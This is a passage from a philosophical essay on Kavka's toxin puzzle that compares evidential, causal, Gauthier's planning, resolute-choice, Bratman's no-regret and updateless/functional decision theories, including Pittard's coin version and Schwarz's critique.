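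The defence applies more directly to the toxin than to the gene, because the common cause here is a state of the agent's own mind. But she may still be unsure whether she was in that state. Kavka's agent spends the last minutes before midnight gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink, and the next day she might wonder whether that amounted to an intention. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that it did and that it didn't, and gives herself a 20 per cent chance of drinking if it did and no chance if it didn't. Drinking would then prove that she had won, while if she refused, the probability that she had won would be 0.4/0.9, or about 44 per cent. The evidential values are $990,000 for drinking and about $444,000 for refusing.

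Eells's argument is also a reply to this. The agent's doubts and her dislike of being ill are the same this afternoon whether or not the muttering counted. If she acts on them alone, she is equally likely to drink in both cases, so she was wrong to put the chances of drinking at 20 per cent and zero.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises two objections to the tickle defence. The first is that an agent who can feel the tickle is not in a genuine smoking-lesion problem, so her case cannot help to decide between the theories. The second is that the lesion might instead work by influencing which decision theory she uses. The first objection does little harm here, because if an agent who knows her own intention does not face a Newcomb problem, evidential and causal decision theory agree about her. The second matters if she is unsure which theory she follows. Eells assumed that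 a rational agent would regard any such influence as negligible.

### Deliberating until the link disappears

Lewis conceded that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also guide people who cannot quite tell how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes this reply and answers that one can compare the best versions of two theories without asking who can follow them. He was more concerned that Eells and Richard Jeffrey had not shown how an agent would come to know her own attitudes. They had assumed that by the end of her deliberation she would know them well enough for the link between act and state to vanish.

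Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation and found that the agent might get stuck. In his model, she keeps a running estimate of how likely she is to choose each act and shifts it towards whichever act currently looks better. The link between act and state weakens as she becomes surer of what she will do.

Apply this to the toxin with the bank closed. She starts out undecided, the link is strong, and drinking looks better, so she leans towards drinking. As she does, the link weakens. When the difference between the two conditional probabilities has fallen to 0.01, drinking and refusing look equally good, and she stops there, inclined to drink but not certain that she will. (Had she started out nearly certain to refuse, she would have ended up refusing.)

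Huttegger argued that she has no good reason to stop at that point. Even when two acts look equally good, she may still learn something by thinking further about her own inclinations, as long as her choice seems to be linked to the payment. In his model, the two conditional probabilities therefore keep moving towards each other whichever way she is leaning. Once the difference drops below 0.01, refusing begins to look better, and she ends up certain that she will refuse. Huttegger worked this out for Newcomb's problem, and the toxin version differs only in having $10,000 instead of $1,000.

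Khan found that the result for Newcomb's problem does not depend on exactly how the link weakens. The result does not extend to Death in Damascus, where an agent tries to avoid Death, but whichever city she plans to be in seems to be the one where Death will be waiting. The toxin offer is not unstable in this way, because refusing to drink is better whether or not the money is in the bank.

Huttegger limits his conclusion to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and the decision rule they accept. Someone might believe that an intention formed at midnight would push her towards drinking independently of her reasons. She might then still regard drinking as evidence of payment, however long she deliberated. If the bank was closed and she followed evidential decision theory, she could then expect to drink, form the intention, and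 finish with $990,000, while a causal agent in her position would get nothing.

That is a real advantage, but it requires both a hidden balance and an agent who does not think her reasons fully explain what she does. Kavka's agent sees her balance, so evidential decision theory has no general advantage over causal decision theory when the billionaire makes his offer once. Pittard likewise finds an evidential rationale for drinking only when the coin is tossed many times. In a single round of his coin version, closing the bank would not help, because the agent chooses whether to drink only if the coin lands heads, and on heads there is no payment that drinking could be evidence of. An evidential agent refuses to drink, and because she would refuse, she would have won nothing on tails either.

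## Can having made a plan give a reason to drink?

Causal and evidential agents both refuse the toxin because they evaluate drinking by itself, when it can no longer benefit them. David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Michael Bratman held that a rational agent must also take account of the plans she has already made. Gauthier and McClennen concluded that she should drink the toxin, but Bratman thought she should not, although his theory would require her to carry out many other plans she no longer felt like carrying out.

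All three face a difficulty that Hinchman (2017) raises about intentions in general. If what is rational for an agent to do depends on her perspective when she acts, it is unclear why last night's decision should matter once the vial is in front of her.

### Gauthier's farmers

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, started with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help first if he expects help in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and does not care what happens to his neighbour. Once he has been helped, returning the help would only make him worse off. Both can see this, so each harvests alone.

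Gauthier assumed that a person aims for her life to go as well as possible. On the usual view, she pursues that aim by choosing, on each occasion, the act that will make her life go best from then on. The farmer who reasons this way ends up worse off by his own standard. Gauthier therefore proposed judging ways of deliberating by how well a person's life goes as a result of using them. That depends both on the acts they lead to and on the acts they make possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. On his view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even if some other act would have better consequences at the time.

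He introduced "intentional compatibility" to say which acts fit a commitment. An act is compatible with a person's earlier acts if she could have done them intentionally while intending this one. For example, withholding help is incompatible with having sincerely promised it, but leaving a plane ticket to Boston unused is compatible with having bought it, because people can buy tickets they do not intend to use.

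A rational agent makes a commitment only if she expects to be better off making it and carrying it out than making no commitment. When the time comes to act, she considers only acts compatible with the commitment and chooses the best of them, as long as she still expects to end up better off than if she had never made it. The farmer's promise passes this test because he is better off harvesting together and repaying the help than harvesting alone.

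The farmer would do better still if he sincerely promised to help and then broke the promise. Gauthier answered that no one can choose to do this. A person may promise sincerely and later go back on it, but if she chose both together, the promise would not be sincere. She also cannot plan to weigh her reasons one way today and another way next week. Gauthier pointed out that if the farmer knows the burden of helping will later seem reason enough not to help, he cannot sincerely promise now.

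Gauthier conceded that it is formally consistent to say that the farmer would be rational to make himself into someone who returns help, but irrational to return it. He objected that this view makes rational deliberation self-defeating, and thought that an account without this defect must be better.

### Paying to be strapped down

If the toxin agent commits herself to drinking and then drinks, she finishes with $990,000, whereas without a commitment she would have nothing. Drinking therefore passes Gauthier's test, and refusing is incompatible with the intention that won her the money, so she should drink. Because she can foresee at midnight that drinking will be rational, she can also form the intention.

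Gauthier knew that many people would find this mad, so he offered a further argument. Suppose that just before midnight someone could strap the agent to a couch with a tube in her mouth. A timed lock would release the toxin, and a second lock would free her afterwards. If the donor accepted this as evidence of her intention, and nothing less unpleasant would do, she would surely agree to it for a million dollars. Even if she would be willing to pay $5,000 to avoid a night on the couch, she would come out $985,000 ahead, counting the toxin too. But making up her mind to drink would win the same million without the bad night, and leave her $990,000 ahead. Gauthier concluded that this must be rational too, and that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

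Kavka could agree that a commitment would benefit her greatly. But the straps leave her nothing to decide in the morning, while an agent who has only made up her mind still has to choose. Mintoff draws this distinction when discussing Howard Sobel's suggestion that a person might make a decision irrevocable by sheer force of will. Sobel compared this to a person handcuffing herself to the stove to avoid answering the door, except that it happens "all in her head".

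Mintoff replies that such a state would not be an intention. People who intend to do something are in favour of doing it, can reconsider it, and work out further steps based on it. A person strapped to the couch may be hoping that the lock jams, just as a handcuffed person may be struggling to reach the door. Gauthier had to stipulate that the donor would not treat the device as a way to avoid having an intention. Without that stipulation, she would get the illness and lose the money.

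### Threats, bad luck and policies

The test has awkward results for threats. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farmers maintain a lane together. The one who lives further along proposes to stop helping, since his neighbour needs the lane anyway and will maintain it alone. The neighbour threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he will have no decent lane, but if he had made no threat, he would have maintained it by himself, which he prefers. Carrying out the threat would therefore be irrational, because it would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. Since he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make the threat. The leaders in Kavka's paradox of deterrence would have the same problem. Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence in the 1980s and now admitted that this reasoning undermined his defence.

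Some assurances fail for a similar reason. Suppose that exchanging help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 0, while working alone is worth 5. The exchange has an expected value of 6.4, so he would like to promise his help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had not made it, so keeping it will fail the test. The most he can sincerely promise is to help if he is lucky. In Gauthier's example, that is not enough for the neighbour, who would expect 8 from accepting this promise and could get 9 by refusing it.

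Gauthier's earlier theory would have solved both problems. It required a person to carry out any commitment that was rational to make given what she knew at the time. He gave it up because someone whose threat has failed has learned that the threat made her life worse, and she would be ignoring this if she carried it out.

Instead he turned to policies. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliation may sometimes lose money, even after the firm allows for the effect on its reputation, and would then be irrational if judged as a single threat. But the policy required the firm to make the threat as well as carry it out, so Gauthier compared retaliating with never having had the policy. On his view, the firm should retaliate if, *at the time of acting*, it expects to be better off with the policy, including the present loss, than it would have been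 without it. Both past gains and expected future gains from the policy count.

Suppose the policy has earned the firm $3 million and will earn nothing more. Retaliation is rational if it costs $1 million, which leaves the firm $2 million ahead, but not if it costs $4 million, which leaves it $1 million behind. A rational policy can therefore include acts that leave the agent worse off than if she had refrained, and worse off than if she had never issued that particular threat. But it cannot include an act whose cost would cancel everything she has gained, or can hope to gain, from the policy.

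For this reason, Gauthier ruled out what he called an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the agent if it failed and she carried it out. The threat might be so likely to succeed that making it had the highest expected value. If it failed, however, she would be better off with no policy of threats at all, so she would not carry it out. She could foresee this, and so could not sincerely adopt a policy that called for it. (Updateless decision theory, which came later, also selects policies, but by their value before any information comes in, so it has no such limit.)

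Pittard's coin version shows what the limit can cost. On tails the agent receives the million if she would have drunk on heads, and on heads she faces the vial with no prospect of payment. Before the toss, a commitment to drink is worth

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $10,000 = $495,000.

But if the coin lands heads, drinking leaves her $10,000 worse off than if she had never committed, so under Gauthier's test for single commitments she refuses. Because she would refuse on heads, she wins nothing on tails. A policy that covered only this toss would not help. A broader policy of keeping every commitment that offered good odds might well have earned her more than $10,000 over the years, in which case she should drink. Whether she should drink therefore depends on how broad the policy is, which the test does not specify.

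Gauthier admitted that no account of reasons can guarantee the best prospects from every point in a person's life. An agent might need to make an apocalyptic threat to save herself, but be unable to make it because she is rational. He had criticised the usual view for making rationality a hindrance, and his own view does this too, though less often.

### Once the money has arrived

MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier's theory does not support keeping even ordinary assurances. Gauthier judges intentions by how well they serve the agent's aim, and her aim stays the same after she has received the benefit. At midnight, the best intention for the toxin agent to have is to drink. At 10 a.m., with the money in her account, an intention to refuse would serve her better by $10,000. If she should act on whichever intention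 is rational to have at the time, she should switch to refusing. She can foresee this at midnight, so she cannot form the intention to drink, as Kavka argued. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem.

Gauthier suggested in correspondence that a person whose commitments lapsed like this would not be deliberating in the most advantageous way, because other people would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agreed, but thought this described what a solution would have to achieve without providing one. As long as she still has the desires she had at midnight, she can use them to re-evaluate her intention in the morning.

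He also argues that the theory contradicts itself about threats. Suppose someone could have herself brainwashed into sincerely threatening an enemy, and that this would probably prevent an attack. The theory seems to require the brainwashing, because her life would go worse without it, and to forbid it, because it would give her an irrational intention. This objection is less damaging than the reversion problem, because Gauthier could say that a rational person cannot *reason* her way to such an intention but may have good reason to *cause* herself to have it.

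MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to change her desires. If making a commitment would serve her present desires but carrying it out would frustrate them, she should first replace them with desires that carrying it out would satisfy. The toxin agent would come to care more about keeping her commitment to drink than about avoiding the illness. By the afternoon, she would most want to drink, so even a causal decision theorist would recommend it. She would not be tempted to change back once the money arrived, because she would judge any further change by her new desires.

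Kavka's contract prohibits hypnosis, so she would have to change her desires without it. MacIntosh thinks that a fully rational person's desires would adjust automatically, much as people come to want the means to their ends. But a means is desirable because it leads to the end, and wanting to drink leads to the million, while drinking does not. She seems no better placed than the job-seeker who would benefit from admiring the president. MacIntosh replies, correctly, that a rational person will undergo the change if rationality requires it. But someone who doubts that the million is a reason to intend to drink will also doubt that it is a reason to want to drink.

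### Can an intention be a reason in itself?

MacIntosh assumes that an act is rational only if it serves the desires the agent has when she acts. Mintoff considers whether an intention could be a reason in its own right. He discusses Sobel's example of someone who offers to pay an agent a nickel now if she intends to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, and who does not care whether she actually hands it over. Mintoff thinks that a rational agent could form the intention and take the nickel. Since rational agents do not intend to do irrational things, he infers that handing over the pencil has become rational, although she had a slight reason not to before she formed the intention.

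The pencil example is a better test than his lawn example, because the payer has no interest in the act. It is like the toxin offer, but with smaller stakes. It may be convincing only because the stakes are so small. Handing over a pencil is so little trouble that most people would do it without reconsidering. If handing it over cost them $10,000, they would reconsider, and many would keep it.

Sobel did not accept that intentions are reasons, and joked that Gauthier's theory lets a person make an act rational just by intending it. He proposed instead that some people value steadfastness, so deciding to do something gives them a further reason to do it. This would make drinking rational for an agent who valued keeping to her decision at more than $10,000. Kavka's agent sometimes breaks promises to herself, so she presumably does not value it that much.

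Mintoff doubts that steadfastness explains even ordinary cases. Suppose a driver has no reason to prefer either of two routes to San Francisco and picks one. Before she sets off, she learns that a new stretch of road has made the other slightly more convenient. She would lose nothing by changing her mind, so she should switch. If her decision had created a large enough bonus for sticking to the first route, she would have to stick to it.

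He also denies that intentions work by suppressing contrary reasons, or by making people unable to act on them, as Stanley Milgram's subjects seemed unable to disobey the experimenter's orders. Anyone who treated her own decisions that way would damage her ability to deliberate. After excluding these explanations, Mintoff concludes that Gauthier's view deserves a closer look. But his argument by elimination depends on the premise that intentions do make otherwise irrational acts rational, and Kavka would deny this of drinking the toxin. Mintoff himself remarks that if a person could revoke her intention to drink, it seems she ought to do so once she had been paid.

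### Resolute and sophisticated choice

There are other defences of keeping to a plan besides Gauthier's. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, distinguishes arguments like Gauthier's, which start from the benefits of a way of deliberating, from arguments that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), appealed to cooperation between a person's present and future selves.

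He contrasted two ways of dealing with a foreseeable change of mind. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it. She predicts that she would refuse to drink the toxin, so she does not form the intention and gets nothing. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. She intends to drink, drinks, and keeps $990,000.

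Sophistication can also be costly in less exotic cases. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes betting at unknown odds. With small sums filled in, she has two options:

- **Bet now.** She receives $1 for certain, and wins $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. Her chance of winning is exactly one third, whatever the mixture.
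- **Wait for the coin.** She then bets $100 on red, or else takes $2 for certain and bets $100 on black (after heads) or yellow (after tails).

Her best plan is to wait, then bet on black if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. This is the same gamble as betting now, with an extra dollar. But once the coin has landed heads, for example, she won't know the odds of a bet on black, so she will prefer red. She foresees this, so she sees waiting as a one-in-three chance of $100 with no sure payment, and she bets now. Whatever happens, she ends up a dollar poorer than if she had followed the best plan.

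An agent with no aversion to unknown odds would avoid this trap without being resolute. The toxin agent has no such aversion to give up, because her preferences about money and illness are ordinary.

Levy reports that McClennen described the toxin agent's situation as a "coordination problem" within one person. But why should her afternoon self cooperate? Jaffray raises this question about resolute choice in general, and answers that a person's successive selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. He adds that cooperation might mean only that each self rules out certain choices, not that it obeys the first self in everything.

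The afternoon self does share an interest in the million, but she already has it. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects to McClennen's idea of a fair bargain between selves because the earlier self will no longer be there to respond if the later one breaks it. A defender of McClennen could point to the farmer bound for Florida, who will also be out of reach. If he has a reason to return the help he received, perhaps the afternoon self has a reason to drink. But the case for drinking then depends on Gauthier's argument that it is rational to return help in such cases, and the idea of a bargain adds little.

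Bermúdez argues in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* that making room for resolute choice creates a more general problem, because using decision theory to assess people's rationality then conflicts with using it to guide their actions. The toxin case is one possible illustration. Someone assessing the agent's two days as a whole might well prefer the plan that earned $990,000, but an agent who wants guidance in the afternoon is choosing only between being ill and being well.

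### Regret at the end of the plan

Bratman looked for a position between resolution and sophistication. According to Alberts in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman found resolution too rigid because it can prevent people from responding to a changed evaluation of their options. Sophistication has the opposite fault, since it cannot explain why people should sometimes keep to an intention they are inclined to drop.

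Bratman's solution, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), was to consider how the agent will feel afterwards. *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* (Hinchman 2016) sets out the resulting "no-regret condition". To form an intention, a person must expect that at the end of the plan she will not regret having carried it out, and that she would regret not having done so.

If the billionaire paid for drinking instead of for the intention, the agent might be tempted to refuse once the vial was in front of her. But she could remind herself that by the end of the week she would be glad to have drunk it, and that if she refused she would regret losing $990,000, so she should keep to her plan. Under Kavka's terms, she already has the million when she decides whether to drink, so she expects to regret drinking and not to regret refusing. She should therefore refuse, and because she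 knows this at midnight, she cannot form the intention to drink.

The condition thus separates the toxin from ordinary temptation, which neither sophistication nor resolution does. Like them, though, it needs an explanation of why a tempted person should defer to a later point of view when she would now rather give in. Bratman starts from the usefulness of planning. People have limited time to reason and need to predict their own behaviour, so they cannot treat every decision as open until the last moment. Hinchman notes that Bratman later based the condition on an account of what gives an agent authority over her actions. The usefulness of planning gives the toxin agent little reason to drink, because she has had plenty of time to think and nobody is making arrangements that depend on her being ill.

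Hinchman argues that expected regret is the wrong measure. In his example, a man about to join a cult that will teach him to hate his parents intends to spend a last week with them and show them that he loves them, though he expects to regret that week for the rest of his life. Under Bratman's condition, he should be unable to form this intention, yet he clearly can. Hinchman concludes that regret matters only from a point of view that continues the outlook behind the plan, which the person may not actually have later. He also narrows the relevant regret to regret at having trusted the intention at all. With these changes, the toxin agent still cannot intend to drink, because she would later wonder how she could have relied on a decision that had already paid out.

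Gauthier's agent might not regret drinking. She could say that people who refuse to drink never get the million, and that she is $990,000 better off than they are. Bratman's agent compares the same $990,000 with the $1,000,000 she could have kept by pouring the toxin away. In the afternoon, only Bratman's comparison is between things the agent can still do, so it is the natural one for someone deciding whether to drink. But an agent who knows at midnight that she will make that comparison in the afternoon doesn't get the million.

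## Why does updateless decision theory drink, and is it answering the right question?

An updateless agent ranks her possible policies once, using the beliefs she had before she learned anything about her situation, and in the afternoon she follows the best one. She therefore never makes the comparison that costs Bratman's agent the million. For Kavka's offer, the best policy is to drink, although another policy appears to pay more.

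### Four policies, one of them out of reach

A policy for Kavka's offer must specify both what she intends at midnight and whether she drinks the vial, so she has four policies to compare. The most valuable is to intend to drink and then refuse, which is worth $1,000,000.

If she could adopt any of the four policies, she would intend to drink and then refuse. But an updateless agent knows her own policy. If it includes refusing, she knows at midnight that she will refuse, and on Bratman's account she then cannot intend to drink. With that policy excluded, she is in effect choosing between drinking, which yields M − c = $990,000, and refusing, which yields $0.

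The next morning she sees the million in her account. A causal or evidential agent would now recalculate and find that refusing is better by $10,000. The updateless agent's policy already specifies what to do if the money arrives. As McAllister observed, she only needs to remember which policy was best.

An updateless agent drinks under Kavka's terms because no policy that includes refusing will earn the money, not out of loyalty to her plans. If Doctor X's scanner detected only whether she was firmly telling herself that she would drink, she would tell herself so, collect the million and pour the toxin away.

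An evidential agent might pay to keep the bank closed, but an updateless agent would not, because she drinks whether or not she has seen her balance. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as an advantage of their theory, because an agent who always acts as she would have committed herself to act never expects information to make her worse off.

### From Gauthier to functional decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) traces policy selection to Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten*. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea in 2004 to a problem with infinitely many decisions. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* followed in 2009, and Christopher Meacham proposed a similar procedure in *Binding and its Consequences* in 2010.

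Meacham had to handle agents who see a prediction of their own choice and do the opposite, so that no prediction could be correct. According to MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, he stipulated that agents may not follow such policies. Yudkowsky and Soares have the predictor forecast what the agent would do *if she saw a particular thing*, and she cannot falsify that forecast by reacting to what she sees. Pittard's billionaire makes the same kind of prediction, because he only has to judge what she would do if the coin landed heads.

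Soares and Fallenstein identify a second idea in updateless decision theory, which concerns what an agent should imagine changing when she imagines choosing differently. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, a causal agent values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so she defects. But the programs must make the same choice. An agent who treats her choice as the output of a procedure they both run compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so she cooperates.

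Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, makes this idea central. The agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure returned a different answer, and supposes that everything that depends on that answer would change too, including other people's predictions. When she observes something, she keeps the probabilities in this calculation the same but changes the question, for example from "what should this procedure return?" to "what should it return when the coin has landed heads?".

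An agent following the published formula chooses one act for the present observation, whereas an agent following the revised version of Dai's theory chooses a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they also prefer to choose policies, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. MacDermott and colleagues add that Dai intended an evidential theory, while functional decision theory resembles causal decision theory with a wider notion of causation. They find the two hard to compare because nobody has fully defined either, though both seem meant to track the same dependencies. In particular, nobody has explained how an agent could learn from observation which facts depend on her procedure's output.

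### One toss of a coin

Pittard arrived at the coin version of the offer through a theological problem. On the view he calls the Responsibility Theodicy, God allows people's bad choices to cause harm because it is very good for people to be responsible for one another's welfare. Suppose Lola notices a rotten plank in a bridge over a gorge. If she reports it, she can take credit for saving young Cyril only if God would otherwise have let him fall. But if she doesn't report it, her chance to save him is gone, so God has no reason to let Cyril fall and an excellent reason to catch him. And if God would catch him, Lola was never responsible for his welfare.

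Letting Cyril fall is God's "toxin". God would have to take it only after the hoped-for good had failed to occur, whereas Kavka's agent already has her money when she decides whether to drink. Intending to take it would not be enough, since Lola's responsibility depends on what God would actually do. Pittard's billionaire case has both features. The billionaire offers the toxin only on heads, when he pays nothing, and he pays the million on tails if and only if the agent would have drunk on heads.

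An intention that she would abandon now earns nothing, so intending to drink and then refusing no longer looks like the best policy. Before the toss, a policy of drinking on heads is worth (M − c)/2 = $495,000. An updateless agent therefore drinks on heads, although drinking is a pure loss of $10,000 by then. Causal and evidential agents refuse.

She gains nothing by randomizing. If she drinks with probability q, and the billionaire pays on tails with the same probability, her policy is worth q × $495,000, which is highest when q is 1. The billionaire doesn't have to be infallible. If he judges her correctly with probability r, drinking is worth ½(rM − c) and refusing is worth ½(1 − r)M, so drinking is better whenever r exceeds 50.5 per cent.

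Philosophers on LessWrong had been discussing a problem with this structure since March 2009, when Vladimir Nesov published *Counterfactual Mugging*. In LessWrong's summary, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The sides of the coin are reversed from the drinking problem, but in both problems the prize is a hundred times the cost. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950, a hundredth of the value of a policy of drinking.

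Nesov made paying harder to justify in two ways. His agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she cannot commit to paying beforehand, whereas Pittard's billionaire explains the terms in advance. Nesov also asked readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so she cannot console herself that many other versions of her are collecting $10,000.

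According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most people say they would pay if they imagine Omega making such offers all the time. But paying would then have a good chance of bringing later rewards, which it doesn't for an agent who faces a single toss. Some of the appeal of paying in the single case may therefore come from thinking of the repeated one.

Gauthier's test for a single commitment forbids drinking on heads, but his earlier theory would have required it. So in this case updateless decision theory agrees with the view Gauthier gave up in *Assure and Threaten*, the paper to which Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of selecting policies.

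### Which idea makes her drink?

Updateless decision theory combines a refusal to use new information with an unusual view of what depends on a choice. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two by constructing theories that have one without the other. One of their test cases is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if the prediction was that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the other $1,000 behind. They worked out the first three columns of the following table, and the last column follows from their formulas:

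| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical twins | Coin version, on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| Functional theory with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Drink |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect | Drink |
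| Functional decision theory | One box | One box | Cooperate | Drink |

All three updateless theories lead to drinking, and none of the others does. So the decision to drink depends on her setting aside the news that the coin landed heads. She does not also need to believe that her choice controls the output of an abstract procedure, because a causal theory that evaluated policies by her starting beliefs would be enough to make her drink.

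This assumes the billionaire judges her as she is when he tosses the coin. Suppose instead that he relies on a brain scan from ten years ago. Changing her policy now cannot affect the scan, so an updateless causal agent would not drink. A functional agent would still drink if she thought the scan had captured the procedure she is now using. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with a blackmailer who steals a copy of a program's original code. If the program is a causal agent that can rewrite itself, it sees no benefit in making itself refuse to pay, because the blackmailer already has the copy.

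### A loss in plain view

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) he explained why he found the theory's advice "insane". In his example, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. Under functional decision theory he should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing has no value as a signal.

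Yudkowsky and Soares accept verdicts of this kind. In one of their cases, a computer program will publish information that costs the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only after predicting that she will pay, and makes this prediction wrongly for 0.09 per cent of people who would refuse. A policy of refusing therefore costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. So she refuses and loses $1,000,000, even when she has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1 per cent, she would pay.

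The toxin drinker loses only $10,000, but her loss is in one way harder to defend than the losses of people who refuse blackmail. In January 2019 a commenter objected to Schwarz that his cases could not arise with a perfect predictor, because a blackmailer who foresaw a refusal would not make the threat. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors. Even with fallible predictors, people who refuse blackmail rarely suffer for it, because their policy usually deters the threat. In the coin version, the coin lands heads half the time, whatever her policy and however good the billionaire's judgement, so half of those who would drink have to do so and get nothing for it.

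Another defence is that the agent cannot be sure which version of herself she is. The billionaire might have to run a detailed simulation of her facing the vial to find out what she would do on heads. If she is the simulation, drinking might cause him to pay the real agent on tails. Even a causal agent would then drink, provided she cared about the real agent's money and thought she had more than about a 1 per cent chance of being simulated. A LessWrong user, dxu, made a similar suggestion about blackmail, and a reader put it to Schwarz in May 2020. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

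That reply seems right if the agent has good reason to be sure that she is real, and nothing in Pittard's story requires a simulation. But an updateless agent would drink even if she were certain that she was real. Soares and Fallenstein say only that she acts *as if* she could not tell her own observation from someone's prediction of it.

Schwarz noticed another oddity, which is that functional decision theory can base an act's value entirely on situations in which nobody performs it. In the coin version, the whole benefit of drinking comes from tails, when there is no toxin to drink. The ordinary answer to what would happen if she drank the toxin in front of her is that she would be ill for a day.

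### Which starting probabilities?

The $495,000 figure is based on a probability of one half each for heads and tails, but by the time she has to choose, she knows that the coin landed heads. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the halves in such a calculation come from. On the updateless view, they come from her starting beliefs, which she goes on using. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, both outcomes keep their equal weight even after she learns which one occurred.

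The exact figures hardly matter for Pittard's case. If h is her starting probability of heads, drinking is the better policy as long as

(1 − h)·M > h·c,

which holds for any h below about 99 per cent. She could also have serious doubts about the billionaire's honesty. With a fair coin, she should drink if she began by thinking it more than 1 per cent likely that he would keep his word on tails.

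It is harder to say which beliefs count as her starting ones. Suppose that, instead of tossing a coin, the billionaire looks up the millionth decimal digit of π and treats an even digit as heads. If the digit is even, someone whose starting beliefs included all the truths of arithmetic would know that payment was never possible and would refuse to drink. Someone who had not worked out the digit would give even and odd a probability of about one half each, and would drink. The instruction to use her starting beliefs does not specify which of these two people she should imitate.

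Evaluating a choice from too early a standpoint can have strange results. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable existence to none, so the theory advises him to have children. He reasons as though his existence were still in doubt, and people in his position who follow the theory have much worse lives than causal agents do.

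Every decision theory based on expected utility needs probabilities, but causal and evidential agents use the beliefs they have when they choose. An updateless agent instead needs beliefs that she once had, or perhaps ought to have had, and no one has ever held a complete set of beliefs before learning anything. Pittard's agent hears the terms before the coin toss, so she can use the beliefs she had then. Nesov's agent has no such moment to go back to. Even Pittard's agent may ask why her beliefs from before the toss should guide her now that she knows more.

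### Acts, policies and information

One could try to settle the dispute by saying that the theories answer different questions. On this view, causal decision theory is about which act to choose, and updateless decision theory is about which policy to have. The theories already agree on a good deal. According to LessWrong, causal and evidential agents in Nesov's problem refuse Omega's request when it comes, but would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Before the billionaire's toss, a causal agent would pay up to $495,000 for a device that forced her to drink on heads, but after heads she would pay up to $10,000 to be rid of it.

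MacDermott and colleagues show that the theories disagree more over whether she should use the information that the coin landed heads than over whether she should choose between acts or policies. Suppose she chooses between policies but uses everything she knows. Once the coin has landed heads, "drink on heads" has an expected value of −$10,000 and "refuse on heads" has one of $0, so she refuses, just as she would if she were choosing between acts. The theories give incompatible answers to the same question of what to do with the vial.

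Yudkowsky and Soares think that the agent should drink even if she never bound herself to do so. The theories would be compatible if updateless decision theory only recommended a policy to people who could still bind themselves to it. They argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to something, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. Commitment devices take foresight and money, so an agent who can do without them has an advantage. They also think that a correct theory of rational choice should not advise people to stop following it, as causal decision theory does when it advises an agent to commit herself.

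They report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this consequence and hold that being inconsistent over time can be rational. This is less strange than it sounds, because someone who would pay for a device before the toss and pay to remove it after heads has not changed her aims, but has learned how the coin landed. The device was valuable because it would have left her no choice, as the straps did in Gauthier's story, and its value does not show what she should do if she has a choice.

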